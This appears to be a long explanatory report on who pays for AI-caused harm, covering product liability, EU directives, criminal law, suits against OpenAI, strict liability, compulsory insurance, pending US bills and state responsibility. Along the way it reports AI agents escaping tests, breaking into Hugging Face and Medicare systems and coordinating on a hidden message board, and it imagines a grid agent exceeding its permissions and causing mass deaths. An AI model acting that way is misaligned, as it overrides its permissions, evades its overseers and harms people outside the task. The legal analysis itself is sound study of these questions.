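In the grid case the agent was for sale, so a court would have to decide whether it was defective. American courts often do this by considering whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Scholars disagree about how to apply such tests to AI, and some would look at average performance. By that measure, an agent that stays within its permissions in 99.7 per cent of runs might do better than a tired human operator.

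The families' lawyers would therefore do better to focus less on the model and more on the product around it. The developer could have required human approval on power grids and warned customers about the three runs. Jurors can understand both failures without knowing how a neural network works.

### The European rules

The European Union has legislated that software can be a product. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and both directives will apply in parallel for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

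Under the new directive, a victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive also eases the evidence problem that Weil describes. Courts can order a company to disclose what it knows, and if it refuses, they can presume that its product was defective unless it proves otherwise. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that to get such an order, a victim must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible.

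If the grid case happened in Europe and the developer had put its agent on the market after that date, the families could demand the test records. The developer might try the "development risks" defence, which excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would be hard to establish because the developer's own tests revealed the defect.

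By contrast, the power company would count as a manufacturer only if it had, for example, sold the agent under its own brand or substantially modified it. Using a setting that the developer supplied probably doesn't count as modifying the agent, so the families would have to sue the power company for negligence under national law.

The directive leaves out a lot of possible harm. Only natural persons can claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. If an agent wiped out billions of dollars without injuring anyone or damaging property, the losses would fall largely outside the directive.

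Member states also have to write the directive into their own laws. In late October 2026, Germany was well advanced in doing so and Spain was at an early stage. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but at the start of December it had not published a draft law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault caused the harm. The directive could have helped the families in the grid case sue the power company, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

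The break-ins of 2026 have revived the idea. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for new rules. But the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about whether to bring liability rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

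Italy already has its own decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets people harmed by an AI system obtain evidence, rely on a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and sue the defendant's insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

### Criminal law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Even the Act's offence of recklessly causing damage requires the person to have broken in intentionally.

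Calo doubts that a prosecution over the incident would succeed. He says a company or individual would have to be at least reckless, by which he means "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. This is a demanding standard, closer to what lawyers usually call knowledge. If recklessness only means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, the decision to restart the tests comes closer to qualifying, provided those who made it knew what the agents had done in June.

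OpenAI says its leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, although some of its staff did. Prosecutors might try to add together what different employees knew. A federal appeals court allowed this in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. But facts scattered among employees are poor evidence that a company intended anything.

The agent's own apparent intentions don't count as criminal intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Under English law an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and Krook thinks a human who had said this would probably have been guilty. The chatbot could not legally have a guilty mind, and its maker hadn't chosen the words. Krook sees the same gap in liability when a user gives an agent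 a lawful task and the agent commits a crime to complete it, as in the grid case.

However, the deaths in the grid case would allow other charges. Manslaughter doesn't require an intention to kill, and a sufficiently reckless or grossly careless decision can be enough. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its equipment. It paid a fine of about \$3.5 million, and no individual went to prison. Prosecutors in the grid case could ask who approved the agent's release after seeing the three runs, and who switched off human approval and why.

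Another crime in Italy's decree fits the power company better. The decree punishes those who endanger lives by omitting mandatory safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems. But the EU has postponed most duties for such systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, until 2 December 2027, so defendants may dispute which safeguards are already mandatory.

### The suits against OpenAI

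The nonprofit LASST's suit over the Hugging Face attack could show how AB 316 works with a law that requires knowledge. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking.

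This may not be enough, because AB 316 removes a defence but LASST must still prove knowledge. OpenAI could argue, without mentioning autonomy, that nobody there knew the agents were inside Hugging Face. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The public record supports this allegation for the agents' earlier conduct, but OpenAI did not detect the break-in while it was happening.

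LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue, since Hugging Face isn't a party to the case. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST says it has grounds under California's unfair competition law because it spent its own staff time and resources on the incident. If the judge disagrees, the case could end without a ruling on who is responsible for an agent's conduct.

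Other suits may also leave that question open because they concern other issues. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June and later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. On 14 October eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI for marketing ChatGPT as safe (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). On 12 November a group of nonprofits asked a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies. The nonprofits rely on executives' own predictions of catastrophe, according to Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*.

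### How a court would divide the damages

If a jury found both the developer and the power company negligent, it would divide the fault between them by percentage. It could also assign a share to someone the families hadn't sued, as the jury in the Tesla case did with the driver. The developer would therefore have good reason to present evidence against the power company and the engineer.

What each company finally pays depends on the state. Suppose that a family is owed \$5 million, made up of \$2 million for lost income and other financial losses and \$3 million for the loss of the person. The jury puts 40 per cent of the fault on the developer and 60 per cent on the power company. If both can pay, the developer ends up paying \$2 million under any of the usual rules. The rules matter when one of them can't pay. If the power company has no money left, the results are:

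| Rule | Developer pays | Family goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability: each company owes the full amount | \$5 million | Nothing |
| Several liability: each company owes only its own share | \$2 million | \$3 million |
| California's mixed rule: each company owes all of the financial loss, but only its own share of the rest | \$3.2 million | \$1.8 million |

For 4,000 such families, the developer would owe \$20 billion, \$8 billion or \$12.8 billion. Florida mostly uses several liability, which is why Tesla owes only its third of the compensation in the Key Largo case. Under the new European directive, the developer would owe the families the full amount even if the power company's carelessness contributed to the deaths, but could then try to recover some of it from the power company.

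Under joint and several liability, a developer that was 10 per cent at fault might have to pay the whole \$20 billion. This can seem harsh, but if the developer pays only its share, the families, who weren't at fault, have to bear the rest of the loss.

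## Should developers pay without proof of fault, and who pays when they cannot?

The families in the grid case would have a much easier case if they didn't have to prove that anyone was careless. American law already drops that requirement for a few activities. Someone who blasts rock with explosives or keeps a tiger must pay for the harm that results, however careful they were. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category.

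### Explosives, tigers and AI models

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets two conditions for this kind of strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Driving fails the second condition because almost everybody does it. Training the most advanced AI models probably meets that condition because only a few companies do it, even though many people use chatbots. Blasting tunnels is similarly uncommon, even though many people drive through them.

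Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity unusually dangerous. A tiger's owner pays without fault if the tiger mauls a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over its water bowl. Likewise, a developer would pay without fault if its agent escaped and attacked a hospital's computers, but a customer the developer had overcharged would need another legal ground for a claim.

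Weil argues that AI meets the first condition because the agents in the Hugging Face break-in got out despite OpenAI's precautions. Given what the August reports revealed about those precautions, the break-in may instead be an example of what happens without reasonable care. A better argument for Weil's view is that no developer can yet reliably keep an agent within its limits, so some danger would remain even if a company took every precaution a court could require.

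Strict liability makes the most difference in the version of the grid case where everyone behaves well and 4,000 people still die. The developer would have to pay their families, who would get nothing under negligence law. Strict liability also gives a careful developer a reason to look for better precautions or release fewer agents, because the developer pays for every accident its current precautions fail to prevent, whereas under negligence law a developer that already meets the court's standard saves nothing by doing more.

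### Is it fair, and what would it discourage?

When a company causes harm without being at fault, the victims bear the cost unless the company is ordered to pay. Many people feel that it shouldn't have to, but such an order doesn't mean the company was to blame. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites a principle that people owe compensation, even without fault, when they impose far more risk on others than others impose on them. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, whereas the people who died in the outage had posed no danger to the developer.

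The families might still never learn who was to blame, because the developer could pay them before anybody asked about the three bad test runs. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by also letting families sue for negligence, but many would understandably take the quicker payment.

A second objection is that users and deployers control much of the risk. The power company switched off human approval. If only the developer has to pay, the next power company has less reason to leave it on. Trout reports that economic studies of liability tend to find developers better placed than operators to prevent harm cheaply, and that this advantage grows as systems become more autonomous or as developers know more that operators don't. This supports making developers pay more, but it doesn't justify letting careless deployers pay nothing. The developer could pay the victims first and then recover part of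 the money from the power company.

Strict liability could also deter useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its system causes but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a diagnostic system saves 1,000 lives a year and causes ten deaths that doctors working alone would have avoided. Its maker might owe \$50 million for the ten deaths, while the 1,000 survivors pay the ordinary price of a scan. If that price couldn't cover the damages, the maker would withdraw the system and more people would die. A government could subsidise the system, which would be fairer than leaving the ten families uncompensated. According to Trout, scholars are unsure how strongly liability discourages innovation.

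Liability without proof of fault is harder to defend for developers that publish their models' weights, because they may earn nothing from a copy that somebody else runs. A developer facing unlimited liability for every copy would probably stop publishing its most capable models. Supporters of the rule can reply that if no insurer will cover a release at a price the developer can afford, the release may be too dangerous. That is sometimes right, but insurers also charge more when they don't know how large a risk is, so a high price doesn't prove that the danger is great.

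### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

Even a perfect liability rule fails if the company can't pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it can't lose more than it owns, however large the judgment. In a hypothetical case, an AI system has a small yearly chance of causing an accident and a much smaller chance of causing a catastrophe. Its maker is worth \$1 trillion and would be strictly liable for both.

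| Event | Chance in a year | Harm | Average yearly cost to everyone | Average yearly cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1 in 100 | \$100 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | \$10 trillion | \$100 million | \$10 million |

The catastrophe accounts for 99 per cent of the expected harm. But the firm can lose only a tenth of the \$10 trillion, so it has only a tenth of the financial incentive it should have to prevent the catastrophe. A safeguard that cost \$20 million a year and halved the chance of a catastrophe would prevent an average of \$50 million in harm each year, so it would be worth buying. But it would save the firm only \$5 million a year, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it.

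The problem is worse for smaller companies. A firm worth \$1 billion would lose an average of just \$10,000 a year from the same catastrophe. Executives have other reasons to avoid disasters, including conscience and their own safety, but these don't come from liability law.

AI companies can run short of money before any catastrophe occurs. Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive attributed the trouble partly to legal and regulatory problems. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, the company hoped to use bankruptcy to resolve the remaining legal claims against it. It estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between \$50 million and \$100 million, and was losing \$8 million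 to \$9 million a month. At the \$5 million per family we assumed earlier, even \$100 million would cover only 20 of the 4,000 families in the grid case.

### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil proposes to create the missing incentive by making companies pay more for smaller accidents, while they still can. When an AI system causes a modest accident that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages in proportion to the uninsurable risk the company had imposed on everyone.

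In the example, the firm already expects to lose \$10 million of the catastrophe's \$100 million average yearly cost, which leaves \$90 million. The smaller accident happens once in 100 years on average, so each one would have to carry

$$\frac{\$90\text{ million}}{0.01} = \$9\text{ billion}.$$

If the catastrophe would also leave no working court to collect the firm's \$1 trillion, the whole \$100 million is missing, and the award rises to \$10 billion.

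The award has to depend on the risk of catastrophe, not just on the accident. If the firm buys the \$20 million safeguard and the jury therefore cuts the award from \$10 billion to \$5 billion, the firm saves an average of \$50 million a year, more than the safeguard costs. But if every accident brought a fixed \$10 billion penalty, the firm would save nothing by making a catastrophe less likely. It might instead spend the money on preventing small accidents or hiding them.

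American courts would be unlikely to approve such an award under present law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. An award of \$10 billion would be 100 times the \$100 million in harm, and the nine-times limit would be \$900 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Although judges can consider harm the plaintiff might have suffered, Weil's proposal depends on harm that other people might have suffered. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff relying on strict liability may be unable to show. A special charge created by Congress might survive a challenge more easily.

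The jury would also have to guess the probability of something that has never happened. The right award would be \$1 billion if the chance of the catastrophe were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, and \$100 billion if it were 1 in 10,000. Expert witnesses could defend any of these figures, and the company and the plaintiff would each hire experts whose estimates helped their case.

Finally, Weil's proposal works only if somebody suffers a smaller accident and sues over it. Hugging Face would have been an ideal plaintiff, but it chose not to sue. There might also be no smaller accident to sue over, because an AI system could behave well until it was able to do enormous damage.

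### Making developers insure themselves

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance before they run a dangerous model. Victims could then collect more than the developer owns, and the developer would pay for the risk every year through its premium. Weil thinks the insurance requirement should begin when a company first uses a model internally, or even earlier, because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test.

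Trout gives another reason to make insurance compulsory. If several companies estimate the danger of a new system, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and its estimate may be the lowest because it is wrong. Economists call this the winner's curse. With compulsory insurance, an insurer's estimate would replace the company's own, so a chief executive's optimism couldn't lower the premium. Compulsory cover also prevents a situation in which only the riskiest companies buy insurance and drive up its price.

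Insurers might also make their customers safer. Trout expects them to model how catastrophes could happen, inspect developers, pay for research and lobby for stricter rules. Insurers often avoid such work because competitors benefit without paying for it. But for a risk this large, insurers would have to pool their money, so they would no longer be competing.

This is plausible but optimistic. An insurer that must pay at most \$200 billion loses the same amount whether the catastrophe costs \$200 billion or \$10 trillion, so the insurer's limited losses create the same problem as the developer's. And although engineers can work out how a pump fails and what happens next, nobody has an equally reliable way to calculate what an AI agent will do.

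### How nuclear power pays for accidents

Trout's model is the civil nuclear industry. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them and no insurer would cover the full liability. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065.

Under the act, each large reactor site must carry \$500 million of insurance, the level since January 2024. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about \$166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of roughly \$25 million. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total a little over \$16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised to consider what else is necessary to compensate the public, including further charges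 on the industry, but it hasn't committed a particular sum.

The policies also cover suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, so the plant's insurance pays even if the reactor's manufacturer made the mistake. For what the law calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the companies give up defences based on their own lack of fault. The threshold is high enough that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided Three Mile Island did not meet it, although insurers paid about \$71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident.

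Under the simpler Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable, and it is strictly liable. Victims don't have to find out whether a valve's designer or the plant's staff made the mistake. Since 2022, each country has had to set the operator's liability at no less than €700 million and require insurance or other security for it. In countries that have also joined a supplementary convention, public money raises the total to €1.5 billion. Some countries go further. Germany, for example, sets no limit on the operator's liability.

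These sums are small compared with the cost of a real disaster. Japan, which isn't in the Paris system, also makes operators strictly and exclusively liable, but without a cap. The owner of the Fukushima plant had 120 billion yen of cover for the 2011 accident and has since paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation. The company didn't have enough money to meet its unlimited liability, so the state provided most of the money for these payments.

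### What carries over to AI

Trout would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Developers would have to carry insurance, and their liability would be capped. Whether an event qualified would depend on criteria such as the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or an effect on critical infrastructure.

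Compulsory insurance and a simple claim for victims would also work well for AI. The families in the grid case could claim from one insurer without first proving whether the developer or the power company was careless. Inspection by other companies might also work. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Trout describes how it once got a company's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to their board and the regulator. In the grid case, such a body could have reported the three bad runs to the developer's board.

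Exclusive liability is a poorer fit for AI. The nuclear rules make the operator pay and protect the company that designed the reactor. Trout's proposal does the reverse, making the AI developer pay and protecting the power company that operates the system. He has some reason for this, because a developer usually knows more about its system than its customers do. But a nuclear operator is a licensed specialist, and nobody would let it switch off a safety system to save on staff. If a power company can switch off an AI agent's safety system for that reason, protecting the company from all liability would be a mistake.

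The cap is also harder to justify. Trout argues that a developer's wealth already limits its liability in practice, so a cap well above what it could pay, backed by insurance, would leave victims better off. He doubts that a cap much above \$200 billion would make developers more careful. But the \$1 trillion firm in the example could pay more than \$200 billion, and a cap at that level would reduce the catastrophe's average yearly cost to the firm from \$10 million to \$2 million. Congress also adopted a cap to get an industry started, while AI companies have grown very large without one.

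Pooling would raise less money than it does for reactors, because there are only a few frontier developers. If six of them each promised \$15 billion, the pool would total \$90 billion, less than 1 per cent of a \$10 trillion loss. Companies using similar methods might also fail in similar ways at about the same time, so all the members could need the money at once.

Nuclear and AI accidents differ in other ways too. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) uses a classification that puts nuclear plant accidents among the less complex risks, because the victims and the location of the harm are fairly clear. It puts attacks on critical infrastructure among the complex and fast-moving ones. An AI system may also harm people in many countries, whose courts may disagree about which law applies and how much to award.

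For losses beyond the cap, Trout suggests government insurance or indemnities. Tran asks why taxpayers should cover losses from a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good, as vaccination does. The question is harder for AI than for nuclear reactors, because a government can count a country's reactors and decide whether it wants another, but nobody could list in advance the uses of the AI systems it would cover. A government that takes on this risk should at least charge for it, because free coverage gives developers less reason to be careful, just as bankruptcy does.

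### Who would pay under the pending proposals

American lawmakers and campaigners have proposed very different rules:

| Proposal | Who pays | For what | What the victim must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Harm from an AI product | A defect, a failure to warn or a broken warranty |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and those who run agents | Hacking by AI agents | That a developer lacked reasonable safeguards when it had reason to know its agent could hack, or that an operator knowingly ran an agent that recklessly did damage |
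| CLAIM Act | Developers and those who run agents | Harm by AI agents, including hacking | Less than now, since the draft aims to make suits by third parties easier |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | Injury, damage, and financial, reputational or psychological harm | Negligence, a broken warranty or grounds for strict liability |
| Rhode Island and New York bills | The developer, if no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was careless | Conduct that would be a civil wrong if a human did it | The AI's conduct and the harm, but not the developer's carelessness |
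| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm | That the model caused it |
| RISE Act | Developers that meet its conditions are immune | Some civil claims over AI tools | Recklessness or wilful misconduct, to defeat the immunity |

The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is closest to Weil's position. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, and its bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Harm counts as catastrophic if, in one event or over 12 months, it includes at least 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, \$1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years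 for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version of the model.

If the grid agent ran on a model that large, its developer would owe the families the full \$20 billion. The bill exempts the power company from strict liability but leaves existing claims in place, so the families could still sue the company for negligence. The Hugging Face attack would fall well short of the threshold, so the bill would do little about the small accidents that come before a large one.

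The state bills would help the families less. Weil explains that the bills make the developer liable regardless of its care only if no user or intermediary was negligent. In the grid case, the power company was careless when it switched off approval, so the developer would probably escape strict liability. The families would have to prove negligence, as they do now, and would be worse off than if the power company had done everything right. This is a serious flaw because catastrophes often involve mistakes by several companies.

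Under the AI LEAD Act, a bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, the families could argue that the developer failed to warn anyone about the three runs. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer may be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The power company could normally leave the case unless it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. But if the developer had no money, the power company could owe everything the developer would have owed. It could then claim the money back from the developer, but that claim would be worth little against a bankrupt company.

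That rule gives deployers a strong reason to avoid developers that can't pay, but it could also ruin a small business that had used its agent carefully. Compulsory insurance for developers would be a better solution, but neither the summary of the AI LEAD Act nor the institute's summary of its own bill includes it. Without insurance, a developer worth \$5 billion could pay only a quarter of what it owed the families.

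The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would extend the federal hacking law to agents. MeriTalk reports that developers could face criminal as well as civil liability. The bill fits the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI knew that its agents could hack and the dispute would be about its safeguards. It may not fit the grid case, because the power company had given the agent access to its systems. It also wouldn't impose strict liability. In an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote that companies should be liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion".

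The RISE Act, by the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would instead give developers immunity. Her office argues that present rules expose them to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools, according to NBC News. That concern is reasonable when a doctor misreads a program's advice, but weaker when an agent acts without a professional checking each step. The bill would not protect reckless developers, so the developer might lose that immunity because of the three test runs.

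### Will any of them become law?

None of the federal proposals was close to passing in the autumn of 2026. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed that neither the AI LEAD Act nor the RISE Act had moved past introduction by 3 August. The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October, had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright noted that no federal statute yet covered liability for AI agents.

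The CLAIM Act, by the Democrat Lori Trahan, was a draft on 7 October (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among the proposals for the new Congress. The Trump America AI Act, by the Republican Marsha Blackburn, was a discussion draft in March (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). Rhode Island and New York legislators had introduced their bills by July. The Future of Life Institute's text is a model for legislators to adopt.

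Federal bills that don't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they are preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

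President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI and could veto a liability bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. On the present count, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Hawley might be one of them, but his own bill requires proof of fault.

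## What do governments answer for?

A government can contribute to an AI catastrophe by using an AI system, by promoting the industry or by failing to regulate it. When it uses AI, as armed forces do to help choose targets, we can judge it like any other deployer. When it promotes AI through subsidies, contracts or export licences, it is more like an investor. Lau and colleagues, for example, report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped. If a Chinese company trained a dangerous model on such chips, American officials would have to explain why they allowed the sale, even though they hadn't built the model.

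The government in the grid case dropped a testing rule. As far as we know, it neither used nor promoted the agent, so any blame it deserves is for failing to regulate.

### When doing nothing is wrong

A government is to blame for failing to prevent a disaster if it knew or should have known of the danger, had the power to reduce it, and could have done so without an unreasonable burden or risk. Failing to pass a law isn't enough to make it blameworthy, because for almost any disaster there is some law that could have prevented it. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown meets all three conditions for blame, unless the sea was so rough that going in would have been suicidal. A passer-by might say that rescuing swimmers isn't his job, but a government is in the lifeguard's position because protecting the public is one of its main duties.

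In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights applied much the same test to a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts reported that methane from the waste could explode and that the tip had no means of preventing this. The city council opposed a recommendation to fix the problem and, later, an attempt to close the tip. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and the waste buried about ten of the homes that people had built nearby without permission. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

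The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life because officials "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk and didn't do enough about it. The government argued that it could not have rehoused thousands of people and moved a huge tip overnight. The judges agreed that they must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, but said a gas-extraction system could have worked at an acceptable cost. Governments often defend inaction by describing the most expensive thing they could have done, so it is worth asking whether they had a cheaper option.

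This duty can extend to privately built AI, because the Court requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, including private ones. If the grid case happened in France, the families could argue that France had left a known danger unregulated. They would probably need to point to a warning nearly as specific as the methane report, since officials can't work out what to fix from a general prediction that AI might go badly. The case against the Turkish authorities was also stronger because they had set up the tip themselves.

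American families would be much less likely to win a claim against their government. The United States isn't a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) its Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't generally require the state to protect people from private violence. Federal law blocks most damages claims over officials' policy choices. Under California's Government Code, a public body isn't liable for harm caused by adopting or failing to adopt a law. These rules stop judges from making policy, but they also allow a government to be seriously at fault without owing damages.

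### When a company's act counts as the state's

If the agent had cut the power in a neighbouring country, that country might want to hold the developer's home state responsible. The main guide to whether it could is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles aren't a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them, but international courts often rely on them.

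Under the articles, a private company's conduct doesn't normally count as the state's unless the company was exercising governmental authority, or was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Permitting or funding an activity isn't enough, and neither is owning the company. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States had armed and funded. It held that the United States was responsible for its own support of the contras, but that their abuses would count as American acts only if the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. A government that subsidises an AI developer is much further from the harm than the United States was in that case.

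A state has fewer excuses when its own officials cause the harm. The International Law Commission describes two Mexican officers who tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, and shot him. Mexico was responsible even though the officers had exceeded their authority, because they had used their official position and the means it gave them. By the same reasoning, a state whose army ran an AI agent probably couldn't escape responsibility by showing that the agent had disobeyed its instructions. The state would have a better defence if the army had hired a contractor to run the agent, because a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders doesn't generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully.

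A state may be responsible for failing to prevent a harmful act that it didn't commit. If a crowd seizes an embassy, the host country isn't responsible for what the crowd did, but it is responsible for any failure to take the necessary steps to protect the building. It can't excuse that failure by saying that its own law required nothing more. So a state that lets developers release untested AI agents could not defend itself on the grounds that its own law allowed this.

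### What states owe their neighbours

Lawyers call the duty to take reasonable steps against such harm due diligence. Two old disputes did much to establish it.

In 1946, British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice never determined who had laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and that Albania should have warned approaching ships. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, but the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

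The *Trail Smelter* arbitration is closer to the problem of AI, because a private company caused the harm. Fumes from its smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 the arbitrators ruled that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. They held Canada responsible and set limits on how the smelter could operate. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, but a state accused over an AI system might refuse.

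The Medicare breach shows how hard it would be to apply these precedents. There is no evidence that American officials knew OpenAI's agent might get into the Australian system, and it appears to have done little damage there, so Australia would have a weak claim against the United States. It would have a stronger one if another agent did serious damage in 2027, since American officials now know that such agents escape. But governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty for harm done through computer networks, and in 2015 a group of government experts at the UN included a version of it only among voluntary norms.

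States can agree in advance to pay for damage, which avoids arguments about what they knew and how careful they were. Under the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, a "launching State" is "absolutely liable" for damage its space objects do on the ground. The term includes a state whose territory is used for someone else's launch, so a government has to pay even if a private company built the rocket. This gives governments a financial reason to supervise the companies that launch from their territory.

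The convention covers only space objects, so it wouldn't apply to the grid case. It also excludes damage to the launching state's own citizens. According to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention*, a country has invoked the convention only once, after Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about C\$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C\$3 million.

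A similar treaty for AI would have to decide which state counts as the launching state. A company might train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell it to a customer in a third. The space convention makes every state involved in a joint launch liable for all the damage, and an AI treaty could do the same. A bigger obstacle is that countries with leading developers would be agreeing to pay most of the compensation. Tran thinks rivalry between states makes a global compensation scheme difficult, but that the danger of sudden attacks on critical infrastructure could briefly give them enough reason to cooperate.

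### What Washington knew and did

By the end of 2026, the American government could not claim to be unaware that AI might cause a catastrophe. The heads of several AI companies had spoken publicly about the possibility. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter warning that losing control of AI could result in human extinction. They also wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about these risks with governments. The break-ins of 2026 then gave officials specific examples.

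Officials did not know about every incident, and companies that kept incidents quiet are partly to blame for that. But a government that chose not to require companies to report incidents can't use its ignorance as a complete excuse.

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The revocation resembles the decision in the grid case, although Biden's order didn't let officials block a model that did badly in tests. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president who opposes the states' precautions has a stronger duty to make sure that adequate federal ones exist.

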